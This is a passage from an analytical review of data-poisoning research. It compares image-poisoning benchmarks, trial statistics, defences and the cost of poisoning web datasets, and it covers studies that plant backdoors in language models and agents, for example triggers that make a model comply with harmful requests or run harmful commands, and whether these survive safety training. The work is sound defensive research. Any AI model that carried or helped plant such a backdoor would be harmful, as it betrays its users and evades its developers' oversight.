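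In the last-layer tests on CIFAR-10, the attacker altered 25 of the victim's 2,500 training pictures, and in the tests that trained from scratch, 500 of 50,000. The benchmark also includes TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, where the attacker could alter 250 pictures. The table again gives success rates in percent.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, last layer, known network | CIFAR-10, last layer, unknown network | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, last layer, known network | TinyImageNet, last layer, unknown network | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
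|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
| Gradient matching | – | – | 26 | – | – | 32 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

(The appendix gives lower rates for several of the CIFAR-10 last-layer tests, such as 16% instead of 22% for feature collision. Bullseye Polytope leads by a wide margin against a known network in both versions.)

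Gradient matching had the highest success rate against CIFAR-10 models trained from scratch, but Bullseye Polytope had the highest on TinyImageNet. Gradient matching's 26% success rate is an average over three victim models. As in the tests by Geiping and colleagues, the rate was far lower on VGG11 than on ResNet-18, the attacker's own architecture.

Bullseye Polytope's lead over gradient matching on TinyImageNet, 44% to 32%, comes from only 25 trials of each attack. Each rate has a standard error of almost 10 points, and the difference between them would have a standard error of nearly 14 if the trials were independent. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that because both attacks were tested on the same targets, but a 12-point lead is still weak evidence that Bullseye Polytope is the stronger attack.

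More surprisingly, Bullseye Polytope worked on a model trained from scratch, where matching features usually fails. Goldblum and colleagues point to the larger images in TinyImageNet, but the architecture is at least as plausible an explanation. On TinyImageNet the victim was a VGG16, the same type of network as the surrogate, while the CIFAR-10 poisons were all made with a ResNet-18. Geiping and colleagues found a similar difference between architectures when they put Bullseye Polytope's objective into their own procedure. It succeeded 79% of the time on a plain 6-layer network and 4% on an 18-layer ResNet, although the test on the smaller network also allowed perturbations twice as large. The benchmark changes the dataset and the architecture together, so it can't separate their effects.

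Geiping and colleagues answered some of these criticisms in *Witches' Brew*, which came out after the first version of the benchmark. Simulating augmentation while making the poisons restored most of their attack's success, though they tested this under their own rules, with a bound of 16/255. When they ran the benchmark, gradient matching averaged 29.67% with one surrogate, close to the 26% that Schwarzschild and colleagues measured. Four surrogates, all ResNet-18s, raised the average to only 33%, and the mixed set of six, which included all three victim architectures, to 40.67%.

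Simulating augmentation works much better when the attacker correctly guesses whether the victim uses it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, tested gradient matching with and without augmentation. The attack succeeded 82% of the time when both sides used augmentation, 39% when only the victim did, and 12% when only the attacker did. Most victims use augmentation, so an attacker who assumes it will usually be right, but the attack may be less reliable against victims with less standard settings.

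### How many trials is enough

At the speed that Huang and Geiping report, making the poisons for 100 independent trials of MetaPoison would take 600 GPU-hours, and the benchmark doesn't include MetaPoison. Halving the standard error takes four times as much computation, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials.

At a success rate of 26%, the formula given earlier yields

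$$\sqrt{\frac{0.26\times0.74}{100}}\approx 4.4\ \text{points},\qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.26\times0.74}{30}}\approx 8.0\ \text{points}.$$

With 30 trials, a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 42% would be compatible with the result, taking two standard errors each way.

Researchers can run 30 trials with less computation by making poisons for only three targets and training ten victims on each set. For MetaPoison the saving is large, because making one set of poisons takes about forty times as many epochs as training one victim. But the 30 results aren't independent, because the attack will succeed on most of a target's ten victims if that target is easy and fail on most of them if it is hard. Retraining therefore provides a lot of information about those three targets but very little about any others.

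The effect has a standard formula. For $k$ targets with $m$ retrainings each, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{km}\,\big(1+(m-1)\rho\big)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two retrainings on the same target. If $\rho=0$, the target makes no difference and the 30 runs count in full, which gives the 8.0 points above. If $\rho=1$, every target either always succeeds or always fails. The 30 runs are then worth only three, and the error is 25 points.

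Figures from Geiping and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how strongly runs on the same target are correlated. On CIFAR-10, they usually trained eight victims for each of ten targets and calculated the standard error from the ten target averages rather than the 80 runs. The version of their attack that did not simulate data augmentation succeeded 32.5% of the time against it, with a standard error of 12.3 points. Treating the 80 runs as independent would have given 5.2 points. The difference implies a correlation of about 0.64, although ten targets are too few for a precise estimate. For each of their three architectures, Zheng and Li used three targets and retrained ten times per target. With the same correlation, a 26% success rate from this design would have a standard error of about 21 points, and the 30 runs would be equivalent to between four and five independent trials.

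The best way to divide training runs changes when poisons take little compute to make and victims take a lot to train. For ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues trained one victim for each of ten targets, which is a better use of ten runs than training more victims on fewer targets. Their 80% success rate at a budget of 0.05% still has a standard error of almost 13 percentage points.

All of these formulas break down when an attack succeeds or fails in every test. Geiping and colleagues report one result as 100% with an error of zero after testing ten targets, but ten successes don't prove that the attack never fails. Schwarzschild and colleagues avoid this false certainty by calculating the error as if the success rate were 50% whenever they see fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures. This gives the largest possible error.

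### Why a percentage budget misleads

Schwarzschild and colleagues also varied the size of the training set from 500 pictures to 50,000, while keeping the share the attacker could alter at 1%. Under the original papers' conditions, the convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 100% to 26% as the dataset grew, while feature collision's rose from 46% to 78% and the clean-label backdoor's rose from 6% to 92%. The convex polytope attack therefore did better than feature collision on the smallest dataset but worse on the largest. The original experiments that the benchmark reproduced tested the convex polytope attack on 500 pictures and feature collision on 50,000, so readers who compared the published success rates were also comparing dataset sizes.

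The convex polytope attack probably declines because its victim trains only a new last layer. Such a layer is sure to fit the poisons only if it has enough weights for the number of pictures, as Shafahi and colleagues pointed out for feature collision. ResNet-18 has 512 features, so its last layer has 512 weights for each class. That is enough to fit 500 pictures but far too few to fit 50,000, so with the larger set the victim can leave some poisons misclassified.

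The share of poisoned pictures depends on the number of poisons and the number of clean pictures, each of which can affect an attack's success. The benchmark's last-layer tests allow the two to be examined separately for feature collision. With 2,500 pictures in total, 25 poisons succeeded 22% of the time and 250 poisons succeeded 93% of the time. With 25,000 pictures in total, 250 poisons succeeded only 14% of the time. In this setting the share was a better guide than the number of poisons, since a 1% share always gave a success rate between 2% and 23%. It was a poor guide for the convex polytope attack, whose success rate ranged from 2% to 33% at the same share.

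Geiping and colleagues ran a related test on ImageNet by throwing away a random half of the victim's training data, poisons included. This halved the number of poisons but left their share of the data unchanged. All five attempts still succeeded. With 70% of the data thrown away, three of five succeeded. Five attempts are too few for a precise rate, but the results suggest that the attacker doesn't need every poison to reach the victim.

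An assessor therefore also needs to know the number of clean pictures and the training regime. If the assessor's dataset is a hundred times larger than the experiment's, the results don't show whether 1% would be too little, enough or more than necessary.

### A target that moves

The mirrored targets in the first table represent a physical object, such as a car, seen from another angle. Schwarzschild and colleagues treat mirroring as a mild change, so the success rates of 7% and 40% should be upper limits for these attacks on physical objects.

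That conclusion holds for an attacker who has one photograph of the target. Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker with more, using 20 cars, each photographed about 100 times while turning through a full circle. With a single photograph, gradient matching worked on views close to that photograph and rarely on others. When the attacker had ten photographs from different angles, ordinary gradient matching succeeded on 82% of the remaining views with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and on 30% to 75% with three other networks.

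Chen and colleagues improved on this by having the attacker match the gradients' lengths as well as their directions. They multiplied the gradient-matching measure, which compares only directions, by the squared distance between the two gradients. Poisons that still look correctly labelled tend to produce short gradients, because the model already fits them well, and a short gradient moves the weights very little. The new measure makes the poisons' gradients longer, so they move the weights further towards misclassifying the known views, and this larger move tends to affect similar views too. Average success across the four networks rose from 64% to 83%.

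Distance alone is not a reliable measure. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, matching distance without direction lowered the success rate from 48% to 17%, while matching both raised it to 56%. In the benchmark, which uses one fixed photograph per target, matching both gave an average success rate of 38% with one surrogate and 45.67% with four.

These results make the physical threat more serious than the mirror test suggested, but the test views were fairly easy. If the ten known photographs were evenly spaced around the car, every test view was within about 18 degrees of one of them. In a harder test, Chen and colleagues photographed five household objects, including a cup and a keyboard, in two scenes with different backgrounds and lighting. The attack succeeded on 55% of the views. The attacker had ten photographs from each scene, so the test didn't measure how well the attack works when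 the object appears somewhere new. On the complete ImageNet, the success rates of 99% and 100% come from one trial each.

They also made poisons on each of four architectures and tested them on the other three. Average success ranged from 23% to 72% depending on the surrogate, and was lowest with ResNet-18. The benchmark gives every attacker a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, which may partly explain its low success rates on unknown architectures.

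### Removing the poisons

Training from scratch with augmentation protects a victim as a side effect. The obvious deliberate defence is to look for the poisons and remove them. Monitoring the model's accuracy won't reveal them, because the models in *Witches' Brew* scored 92.1% on ordinary pictures when poisoned and 92.3% when clean.

Most filters search for outliers, training examples that differ from the rest of their class. Goldblum and colleagues note that comparing raw inputs works only for simple data, because two pictures of the same thing can differ in almost every pixel. Later filters compare features instead. They are suited to detecting feature collision poisons, which may, for example, be labelled "dog" but lie among the bird images in feature space.

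Gradient matching leaves no such trace. Geiping and colleagues ran an outlier filter on CIFAR-10 with a poison budget of 4%, or 2,000 pictures. When the filter removed 500 pictures, 248 were poisons, compared with 200 expected by chance. When it removed 1,000, 467 were poisons, compared with 400 expected by chance. That still left more than 1,500 poisons in place, three times as many as the attack normally needs. The test covers one type of filter and one attack, so it doesn't rule out filtering as a defence. An attacker who knows which filter the victim uses can also plan for it. Goldblum and colleagues describe attacks that fool some outlier detectors by placing the poisons close to one another, so that none looks isolated.

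Defences designed for backdoors don't protect against poisoning that targets a single picture. Several of them search the finished model for a trigger, which is a small change that would push many different pictures into the same class. A model that has learned to misclassify one picture of a bird contains no trigger, so this search can't detect the poisoning.

### Limiting what any one picture can do

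The victim can also train with *differential privacy*, which limits the influence of every example, so the victim doesn't have to identify the poisons. It was invented to keep a model from revealing personal data, but the same limit applies to poisons. The victim shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length and adds random noise to the result.

Geiping and colleagues found that adding noise during training can push their attack's success below 15%, but accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures then falls by more than 20 points. That figure is only a rough guide to how much accuracy is lost, because they shortened the average gradient of each batch. The standard method shortens each example's gradient separately and might do better or worse. They also found that an attacker who knows the noise level can recover some of the attack's success by adding similar noise while making the poisons.

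Differential privacy comes with a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of poisons grows. In its simplest form, changing one training example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\eta}$, where the victim chooses $\eta$. Changing $n$ examples can multiply it by at most $e^{n\eta}$. Suppose a clean model would misclassify the target 1% of the time, and the victim wants to guarantee that 500 poisons can't raise this above 10%. Then

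$$e^{500\eta}\le 10,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \eta\le\frac{\ln 10}{500}\approx 0.005.$$

That is far stricter than the values of 1 or more common in practice and would require much more noise. The measured protection is often far better than the guarantee. Goldblum and colleagues call this gap "massive" and say it is unclear whether the guarantee is too pessimistic or the attacks tested so far are too weak, so an assessor shouldn't assume that the guarantee is too pessimistic.

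Voting provides another kind of guarantee. The victim splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and picks the class with the most votes. An altered picture can influence only the model trained on its part. The method is quite practical against five poisons, but 500 poisons in different parts can switch 500 votes and reduce the winning class's lead by at most 1,000. To be safe, the victim needs a lead of more than 1,000 votes and therefore more than 1,000 models. With 50,000 pictures, each model would train on fewer than 50 and be very inaccurate. This illustrates why Goldblum and colleagues consider guaranteed defences far from useful at realistic scale.

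### Defences that cost less accuracy

The victim can also damage the poisons without finding them. An attack with a tight perturbation bound depends on small, precise changes to pixel values, and coarse processing can erase them. Chen and colleagues tested this against their own attack on the rotating cars. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 90% of the time and the victim's accuracy was 92%. Compressing every training picture as a JPEG reduced success to 0.07%, but accuracy fell to 83.6%. Rounding the colour values to fewer levels reduced success to 2.5% and accuracy to 89.3%, while blurring had no effect.

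Rounding compares very favourably with differential privacy, since it stopped almost every attack and lowered accuracy by less than 3 points. Chen and colleagues also tried EPIc, which tries to spot harmful examples during training. It reduced accuracy less than differential privacy did, but left about 20% of the target's pictures vulnerable.

Goldblum and colleagues report that stronger augmentation, such as *mixup* (blending pairs of training pictures and their labels), disrupts both targeted attacks and backdoors without reducing accuracy. Some of them helped develop this defence, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

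These defences still need to be tested against an attacker who expects them. Ordinary augmentation seemed to be a good defence against gradient matching until Geiping and colleagues included it in their calculations. An attacker might do the same with compression or mixup. Rounding is harder to include because its gradient is zero almost everywhere, though attackers can often replace it with a smooth approximation. Until someone has tried this, a victim can reasonably use rounding as one layer of protection, but an assessor shouldn't assume the 2.5% will hold.

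## Pricing access to the training data

Poisons have no effect until the victim collects them and trains on them. An attacker therefore pays twice, once to make the poisons and once to get them into the training set. *Mithridates* (2023), which proposes a way to audit training pipelines for weakness to backdoors, treats the second cost as roughly proportional to the amount of data the attacker compromises, because platforms moderate uploads and data collectors may limit how much they take from one source. If crafting costs $C$ and the attacker needs $n$ poisons that each cost $a$ to place, the total is about

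$$C+n\,a.$$

A more efficient algorithm lowers only the cost of crafting the poisons, not the cost of placing them in the training data. On ImageNet, gradient matching cut the crafting cost from over $36,000 to under $12. If placing the poisons cost another $60, the total would fall from about $36,060 to about $72, which almost anyone could pay. Halving the crafting cost after that would save only about $6. The attacker would then gain more from an algorithm that succeeds with fewer poisons, because that lowers the cost of access.

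Outsiders cannot always buy access to training data. If a company takes all its own photographs, for example, an outsider has nothing to buy, however little the poisons cost to make.

### The price of abandoned websites

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses, each with a caption or a person's name. The publishers leave out the images because of storage, privacy and copyright, so users download them from the original websites. Some of those sites' domain names expire, and whoever buys one controls what later users download from it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how much of ten such datasets an attacker could control this way.

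At 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 41,000 of its roughly 408 million captioned pictures) would have cost about $60 a year, or about a seventh of a cent per picture. Older datasets generally had more lapsed domains, but new ones had some too. On the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of it, because some domains had lapsed while its makers spent nearly a year collecting it.

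An attacker who takes over a site affects only people who download the dataset afterwards. To count them, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset, logged the requests and returned no images. They report more than 800 downloads over six months, including at least ten a month for LAION-400M. For $60 a year, an attacker could have reached at least 120 downloads of that dataset, but would not have known who the users were or what they meant to train.

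Carlini and colleagues also tested whether so few pictures would be enough. In a local copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025%) for each target, then trained a model that matches pictures to text. The model assigned six of ten targets to the wrong class that the researchers had chosen. They also tried to make an image generator's safety filter flag another ten pictures, all harmless, and it flagged nine. The domains needed for each set of ten would have cost at most $1,000. The success rates are rough because there were only ten targets per goal and a single training run.

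These poisons took no computation to craft. Carlini and colleagues used copies of the target picture, under existing captions that suited the attacker. In the bird example, the attacker would add the bird photograph with the label "dog". A person checking labels would notice, but nobody checks 400 million captions by hand. An attacker therefore gains nothing from a more efficient clean-label attack against a victim who trains on such data. Clean-label crafting is worth the computation when outsiders can get pictures into the collection but somebody checks the labels.

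### What has changed since

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets. By 2024, six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, came with *cryptographic hashes*, short codes computed from each picture that stop matching if anyone changes the picture. Carlini and colleagues also gave the most popular download tool an option to check the hashes. When a user turns this option on, the tool discards any picture that an attacker has swapped.

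The check also discards pictures that somebody has merely resized or re-encoded. Of the 3.3 million pictures in an older dataset, CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Users therefore have a good reason to leave the check off, and LAION-400M's maintainers made it optional. Three large datasets published after the warning had no hashes. Reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that this is true of every large dataset of the past decade. Before relying on the $60 figure, which is a 2023 price, an assessor should ask whether the victim checks hashes.

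Hashes don't help when a developer collects fresh data from the open web, since there is no trusted original to compare it with. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied one such route, public comments on web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the text for language models. In saved copies of those pages, they replaced comments with their own text and then applied the processing steps of one open dataset. The text extractor kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters:

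$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013.$$

To get 250 documents into the training set, the example Graf and colleagues use, an attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. On pages that have one, about 4% of comments reach the training set, so about 6,300 comments would be enough. Both estimates are probably too low, because Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites and so didn't measure the effect of moderators and spam filters.

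They also found that 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments passed the filters, not much more than the 5.5% of pages with poisoned ones. The filters remove poison mainly because they remove most pages with comments. With the cleaning that *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* relies on, an attacker would need about 18 times as many comments in this pipeline, which makes access harder but doesn't prevent it. Other developers may filter more strictly.

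### How much one website can supply

Schwarzschild and colleagues looked at a smaller-scale case in which the victim collects pictures with a search engine. They searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The largest source for each class supplied between 5 pictures (for frogs) and 14 (for dogs), with an average of about 8.

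The attacker in the bird example alters 500 of 5,000 dog photographs, or 10%. Whoever controlled the largest source of dog pictures could do this if that source still supplied 14% of the results beyond the first hundred. In most of the other classes, one source would not be enough. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that with 1,000 classes, 10% of one class is only 0.01% of the data, which is a tenth of the share that Geiping and colleagues usually poison on ImageNet.

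This case study seems to conflict with the $60 estimate because it measures what one source can supply, while Carlini and colleagues priced control of many minor sources at once. For an attacker limited to a single website, access may be the harder part of the attack even when it is free.

### Three kinds of attacker

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners and concluded that researchers assume attackers can alter impractically large shares of the training data. Grosse and colleagues distinguish people with access through the company, such as employees and clients, from third parties. Treating data suppliers as a third group helps in judging an attack's efficiency and generality.

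| | Outside contributor | Data supplier | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | a small share, usually only by adding data | a large share, often with its labels | data, labels and training code |
| Knowledge of the model | little, unless the victim uses a public network | the task, perhaps not the network | potentially complete |
| Computing power | whatever they can rent | a firm's budget | possibly the victim's own machines |
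| Does a cheaper attack matter? | while crafting costs more than access | rarely | no |
| Does a more general attack matter? | yes, if the victim checks labels | yes, if several customers check labels | no |

Lu and colleagues note that an outsider can normally only add data, because changing existing data requires breaking into the victim's database. Outsiders gain the most from a generally applicable attack, because they may not know which network the victim uses or how the victim trains it, and some of their poisons may never reach the training set. A more efficient attack helps them only while crafting the poisons costs more than getting them into the training data, as it did for MetaPoison on ImageNet.

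A supplier who sells labelled photographs can put false labels on some of them without any computation. If the buyers check labels, the supplier needs clean-label poisons, and a general attack lets one batch work on several buyers' models. The supplier can probably afford the computation with or without a general attack. The larger risk is that a buyer who discovers the poisons will know who sold them.

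An insider with full access can change labels, the training program or the finished weights, so better poisoning algorithms hardly affect the danger from such a person. An insider who expects an audit might prefer clean-label poisons because they are less conspicuous. But that insider would already know the victim's network and training regime, so an attack that works only against that setup would be enough.

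When the training data is private, the main poisoning threats are suppliers and insiders. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* notes that users usually collect their own fine-tuning data in amounts small enough to control, and that companies can protect internal databases with access restrictions. These measures keep outsiders away but do little against someone who already has permission to edit the data.

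### When one victim is enough

Even an outsider may not need a general attack. An attacker who wants to corrupt one company's model, and knows which public network the company starts from, can choose the attack that works best on that network. For example, Bullseye Polytope's low success rate on unknown networks doesn't matter to an attacker who can expect its 85% success rate on a known one. Zheng and Li's criticism that feature matching works only in limited settings also matters much less if the victim's setting is one of them.

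How sure the attacker must be depends on how much success a general attack gives up. In their last-layer tests on CIFAR-10, Schwarzschild and colleagues compared feature collision using one surrogate with a version using several. With 100 poisons among 2,500 pictures, the single-surrogate version succeeded 59% of the time on a known network and 5% on unknown ones. The rates for the other version were 40% and 33%. If $q$ is the probability that the attacker has identified the network correctly, the narrow attack is better when

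$$59q+5(1-q)>40q+33(1-q),$$

which means when $q$ is above about 0.6. With 250 poisons, the threshold is about 0.79. The several surrogates may have included the supposedly unknown architectures, in which case these thresholds are too high for a network that the attacker didn't anticipate.

Many companies start from the same few public networks, so even a narrow attack can have many victims. An assessor responsible for one system should look for the attack that works best against that system, even if it fails everywhere else. Generality matters more to someone assessing a public dataset, because its users train many kinds of models.

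### Confirmed cases and demonstrations

Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already exploited lapsed domains. In CC-3M, they found one domain that had changed owners and now served different pictures, but the new owner was only showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, they examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most altered pictures, and found nothing malicious. Their sample could have missed an attacker who changed only a few pictures, and their LAION-400M downloads ended in August 2022. They knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

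The clearest confirmed case of poisoning is still Microsoft's chatbot Tay. The only other clear account comes from the earlier survey by Grosse and colleagues, in which a practitioner reported sabotaged labels.

The rest of the evidence, including the tests on Google AutoML, is from demonstrations. Carlini and colleagues replaced pictures only in their own copy of LAION-400M, and Graf and colleagues altered only saved copies of web pages.

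These works confirm very few real cases of poisoning, and none in which an attacker used computed poisons against a deployed model. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because the victim of a targeted attack may never notice it. But in both cases with a clear account, the people responsible already had access to the training data and needed no algorithm.

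## Assessing attacks on language models

As with photographs, an attacker who controls the labels needs little computation, and text rarely has a separate labeller. In *pretraining*, a language model first learns to predict each token in a huge collection of documents from the tokens before it, so every document already contains the right answers. Developers then fine-tune the model on sample conversations, and whoever contributes a conversation usually writes both the request and the reply.

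An attacker can write the behaviour the model should learn directly into the training text, without using a surrogate model, computing gradients or bounding the perturbation. *Winter Soldier* is an exception, as it adapts gradient matching for attackers who want to keep the planted behaviour itself out of the training text.

Crafting poisons for a language model takes almost no computation, so an attack's efficiency depends on how few poisons it needs. An attacker can try the same documents on every model, but to assess general applicability, researchers have to test which models learn the behaviour.

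### A fixed count instead of a fixed share

Earlier studies of pretraining set the poison budget as a share of the data, such as 0.1%. If attackers needed a fixed share, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from random weights, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed amount of computation, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice as much. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they trained three models with 100 poisoned documents scattered through the data, three with 250 and three with 500.

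They planted a simple backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the average *perplexity* by more than 50. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, and it is low for sensible text and high for gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

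The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion. As a share of the smallest and the largest, 250 documents come to

$$\frac{250\times1{,}680}{6\times10^{9}}=0.007\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{250\times1{,}680}{260\times10^{9}}\approx0.00016\%.$$

If success required poisoning a fixed share of the training data, an attack that worked with 250 documents on 6 billion tokens would need almost 11,000 on 260 billion. Poisoning 0.1% of the larger set would take about 155,000 documents. Souly and colleagues report a poisoned share of 0.0035% for their smallest model, based on the 12 billion tokens it gets under the usual rule for matching data to model size. Their smallest training set was half that size.

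Souly and colleagues tested only three numbers of poisoned documents, so the number an attack needs could vary somewhat and still appear "near-constant". If it rose from 110 for the smallest training set to 240 for the largest, 100 documents would still fail and 250 would still succeed at every size. Such a rise is less likely because the backdoor began to work after a similar number of poisoned documents at every size. Even that increase, roughly a doubling, would be small compared with the 43-fold growth in the data.

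### Other behaviours and fine-tuning

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, so Souly and colleagues also tried to make a model switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. They resumed training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original training. When they varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. How often these examples appeared made little difference, but putting many of them into the same batch made each one less effective.

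In a related test, they poisoned Pythia after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training batches. Each time, four batches made up entirely of poisons were enough. That is 4,096 examples, about 16 times 250. Packing the poisons together probably wasted some of them, but an assessor still shouldn't treat 250 as a general figure. They found that the number needed hardly depends on the amount of clean data, but it can vary with the behaviour and the way the model trains.

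Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's public model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the success rate. They also poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which hides the model's weights and much of the training method. The language-switching version needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They ran most settings only once for the largest dataset.

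They fitted a formula to those runs. With $n$ poisons among $D$ examples, the success rate $s$ is approximately

$$s=(2/D)^{0.9^{\,n}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=\frac{\ln\big(\ln(D/2)\,/\,\ln(1/s)\big)}{\ln(1/0.9)}.$$

For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 32 poisons among 1,000 examples and 37 among 100,000. Both numbers are below the 50 to 90 seen in the runs, possibly because the published 0.9 is rounded, but the increase of about 17% doesn't depend on that value. A hundred times more data therefore gives the victim very little protection within this range. Souly and colleagues found the formula by an automated search and warn that slightly different data could produce a different formula, so it is a poor basis for predictions about much larger datasets.

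The victim's learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, mattered far more than the size of the dataset. When Souly and colleagues varied the learning rate on GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of poisons needed for 80% success ranged from 20 to 90. An assessor who has a poison count from one fine-tuning experiment should therefore ask about the learning rate before the size of the dataset.

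### Behaviours that need more data

Souly and colleagues name three questions their work leaves open: whether the attack can teach more complex behaviours, whether its effects survive realistic safety training, and how to defend against it. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, so the work also leaves open whether the result holds for larger models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that getting models far smaller than the leading systems to produce gibberish doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading system to steal data.

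Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test so far in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They tried to make an *agent*, a language model that can act on a computer, run a harmful command when a trigger appeared. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then gave them a clean version of the later training that turns a language model into an agent. With a budget of 0.1%, the attack on the largest model succeeded 92.7% of the time with one kind of trigger and 10.5% with another.

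This budget of 0.1% is far larger than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 0.0005%, which came to 2,500 documents of about 200 tokens each, so 0.1% would be about 500,000 documents of that length. With the less effective trigger, the attack succeeded 1.4% of the time using 2,500 documents, compared with 20.0% in a matching run at 0.1%. Hu and colleagues didn't vary the size of the dataset, so the result is compatible with an attack needing a fixed number of documents regardless of dataset size. However, that number appears to be much higher for a usable attack on an agent than for one that makes a model produce gibberish.

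Counting only documents can be misleading. The 2,500 short documents contain about 500,000 tokens, only about a fifth more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 long ones. Nobody has shown whether document count or token count better predicts an attack's success, so an assessor needs both.

The success rates are also more generous than the ones for images. Hu and colleagues gave the model 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if any of them contained the harmful command. If every attempt had an 8% chance, independently of the others, the reported rate would be

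$$1-(1-0.08)^{32}\approx93\%.$$

So with a rate of 92.7%, the success rate per attempt could be as low as about 8%. Hu and colleagues justify their measure by pointing out that an agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for a widely used agent, but assessing the risk to a single request requires the rate per attempt.

There is more direct evidence that complex attacks need more poisoned examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested planted behaviours that depended on up to ten separate cues appearing together, using up to 10,000 poisoned examples. Even with 10,000 examples, some runs failed when nine cues were required, and most failed when ten were. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tried to plant an agent behaviour in 161 fine-tuning runs. They found that success depended on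 the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data, but no attack worked with fewer than 750.

Not every attack succeeds at a fixed count of poisoned examples. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that their attack's success depended on the share of the data that was poisoned. They also claim that the attack works across source models, trained models and targets, and report that data-level defences didn't stop it. The benchmark results showed no single rule for image attacks either. The case for a fixed count is strong for simple backdoors, where the poisoned text directly demonstrates the behaviour, but an assessor should test other attacks before assuming that it applies to them.

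### Surviving the later stages of training

After pretraining and fine-tuning, most language models go through *preference training*, which teaches the model to favour the better of two replies. Some models then learn by trial and error on tasks that a program can check. A backdoor planted in pretraining has to survive every later stage to affect users.

Published results seem to conflict on whether the effects of poisoning survive later training. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* summarises an earlier study with a 0.1% poisoning budget, in which three of four implanted behaviours survived fine-tuning and preference training. The fourth, compliance with harmful requests, mostly disappeared. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training deactivated a backdoor from the previous fine-tuning stage. That backdoor also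 made the model give harmful replies. It was created with only about 22 poisoned examples among 24,500, so a backdoor created with more might have lasted longer.

Souly and colleagues simulated safety training by further training their language-switching models on German questions with English answers, the opposite of the planted behaviour. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and a longer round reduced it almost to zero on Pythia. Continuing Pythia's pretraining on clean text weakened the backdoor much more slowly.

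In Hu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the harmful command persisted through each stage of training. For the largest model and the more effective trigger, the success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% at the end.

Most of these results could be explained if later training removes a planted behaviour only when it teaches the model to do the opposite. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, so it weakens backdoors that make them comply. The preference training in Hu and colleagues' experiments dealt with harmful conversation and had little to do with commands. This explanation is incomplete, because their fine-tuning data also included many ordinary commands, which didn't remove the harmful one. None of these studies tested the explanation directly. If it is right, safety training protects least against behaviours the developer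 didn't anticipate.

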